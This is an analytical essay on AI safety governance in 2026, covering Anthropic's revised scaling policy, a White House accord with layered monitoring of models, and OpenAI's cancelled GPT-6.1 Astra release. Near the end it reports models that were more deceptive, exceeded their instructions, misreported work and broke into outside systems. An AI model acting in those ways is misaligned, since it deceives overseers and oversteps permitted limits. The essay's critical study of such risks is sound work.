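Anthropic reached that position in February 2026, when it rewrote its policy. It had described the old version as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that kept the risk acceptable. The new version no longer implies that the company will pause if it cannot meet that standard.

Anthropic says it had expected capability thresholds to produce agreement about the risks, but it often could not tell whether a model had crossed one, so it had a weak case for asking others to act. The US government had moved slowly and cared more about competitiveness. One company might also be unable to provide some of the later safeguards, especially SL5, which RAND said would probably require help from the national security community. Anthropic also argues that if it slowed down alone, less careful developers could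 take the lead. Williams and Freund add that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to declare a threshold crossed, because doing so could trigger expensive measures or a pause.

Protection against theft by states (RAND's SL4) is now a recommendation for the whole industry. Anthropic still commits to the safeguards it already has. It also promises to publish a roadmap of safety goals, which it says are not hard commitments, and to report on the risks of its models every three to six months.

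Anthropic also removed the requirement to explain how it had reduced the risks to an acceptable level once a model could do all the work of a junior researcher at the company. The only remaining threshold for AI research is a model that can compress two years of progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one, which comes later and leaves less time to prepare. The AI Futures Project's November estimate of 1.7 times the historical rate suggests that this threshold of roughly two may not be far away, though the measures may not match exactly.

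Zvi reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders saw the change as a broken commitment, and that some concluded no laboratory's safety promises are worth much. Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, replies in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the policy always allowed Anthropic to revise key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. He accepts that people could easily have thought it was more binding than that.

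Williams and Freund, two researchers at the think tank GovAI, disliked the change at first but came round to it, because they already doubted that Anthropic would keep its pledge to pause and they prefer an honest policy. But they think a pause would have been a credible signal of danger, and that a report that admits to unacceptable risk and still justifies release will not cause the same reaction. They also note that Anthropic mostly evaluates its own work, and that a company that blames the lack of collective action should push harder for regulation.

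Anthropic found that some safeguards would take longer to develop than the models they were meant for, and it dropped the requirement to have them in place first so that development could continue. On the whole, it was right to be open about this, but disclosure alone provides no protection. The public will learn from the risk reports that a safeguard is missing, which is useful if a government then acts.

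The old policy was better at getting safety work started than at stopping development. It pushed Anthropic to build better filters for dangerous biological and chemical content and to activate stricter safeguards in May 2025. This suggests using separate rules for starting safety work and for stopping development. If crossing a low threshold only required the company to design a refit, its managers would have little reason to deny crossing it. They would still be tempted to deny crossing a higher threshold that stops development, so somebody outside the company should decide when a model has reached it.

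OpenAI's August pause on some Astra work shows that an internal rule can also stop development, at least for a few weeks. But both companies began changing their rules when they came close to the most demanding requirements. OpenAI's revision, which Constantin (2026) describes in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, need not weaken its rule.

### The White House accord

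Governments could make such rules apply to every developer. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed on 29 September 2026, asks the companies to check themselves. Republic World's *'Morally Binding' But Voluntary* quotes the one-page text, which describes four layers of control: monitoring of models during training and use, an internal team that checks the monitoring, an external auditor, and an independent committee of the board.

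Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord names no common auditor or testing method, so each company could pass a different test. The accord also has no capability trigger, so it does not say when a company must have stronger safeguards or what it must stop doing without them.

Supporters of the accord disagree about how much it achieves. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Trump's adviser David Sacks praised the companies for "accepting responsibility", while Dario Amodei, who signed for Anthropic, called the accord only "a start".

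Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward* is more critical. Its author negotiated security agreements for CFIUS, the US committee that reviews foreign investments. By law, those agreements must be effective, verifiable, monitorable and enforceable. The accord says that the companies "believe" each of them "should" have controls, and a government lawyer would strike out both words because nobody can show that a company has broken such a promise. The accord does end by saying that the companies are committed to the controls and that it may make sense to turn them into law, but it sets no penalty for breaking that commitment.

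Since then the companies have accepted some dates. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that on 3 December they agreed to form an internal team and hire an external auditor by the end of the year, and to have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027. They also aim to have the board committees meet by that date. Outsiders can check whether a company has hired an auditor, so this is an improvement on "should". The auditors may start a month before there are minimum standards to audit against, which is awkward, but they could use the month to help write them.

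Comparable audits would take more preparation. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticises OpenAI's proposed federal law for presenting its obligations as a list when they form a sequence with unstated prerequisites. Third-party audits and evaluations of severe risks are among the requirements that depend on missing steps. The accord has the same weakness, since audits that let the public compare companies need shared tests. The government has not always helped outsiders judge its own checks either. Nolan's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reports that officials met the companies in August to clear up confusion about the rules for frontier models, but did not publish the framework.

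### The release OpenAI shelved

OpenAI has enforced at least one readiness test at a commercial cost. It cancelled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to put into ChatGPT and its programming tool Codex. The news came a day before its annual developer conference. The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* calls it a rare case of a major developer withholding a model on safety grounds.

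Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said of GPT-6.1 Astra's poor results on honesty and permission that safety and alignment always involve a trade-off (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, OpenAI had made the model less likely to give up on difficult tasks, but this also made it more likely to exceed its instructions.

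The decision is encouraging, but it was probably easier than a pause in a close race. OpenAI still had GPT-6 Astra to sell, and customers would not have liked an agent that misreported its work. The gate also came at the end of development, too late to prevent a theft. Basu mentions a New York Times report, published the day after the news, that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began breaking into outside systems. Those warnings came when stopping would have interrupted research, not just a product launch.

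According to 80,000 Hours, OpenAI released the earlier model, GPT-6 Astra, even though its testers had told the company they could not tell whether it was safe. So an inconclusive result did not stop that release, though a clearly bad one stopped the later model's. Under the readiness tests above, both models would have had to wait, because no independent reviewer had accepted a safety case for either. In November OpenAI said that a model now needs a safety review before it moves from research to internal use, and another before public release. Its own staff and a committee of its foundation's board may oversee the decisions, but the company has not said that an inconclusive review would stop a model.
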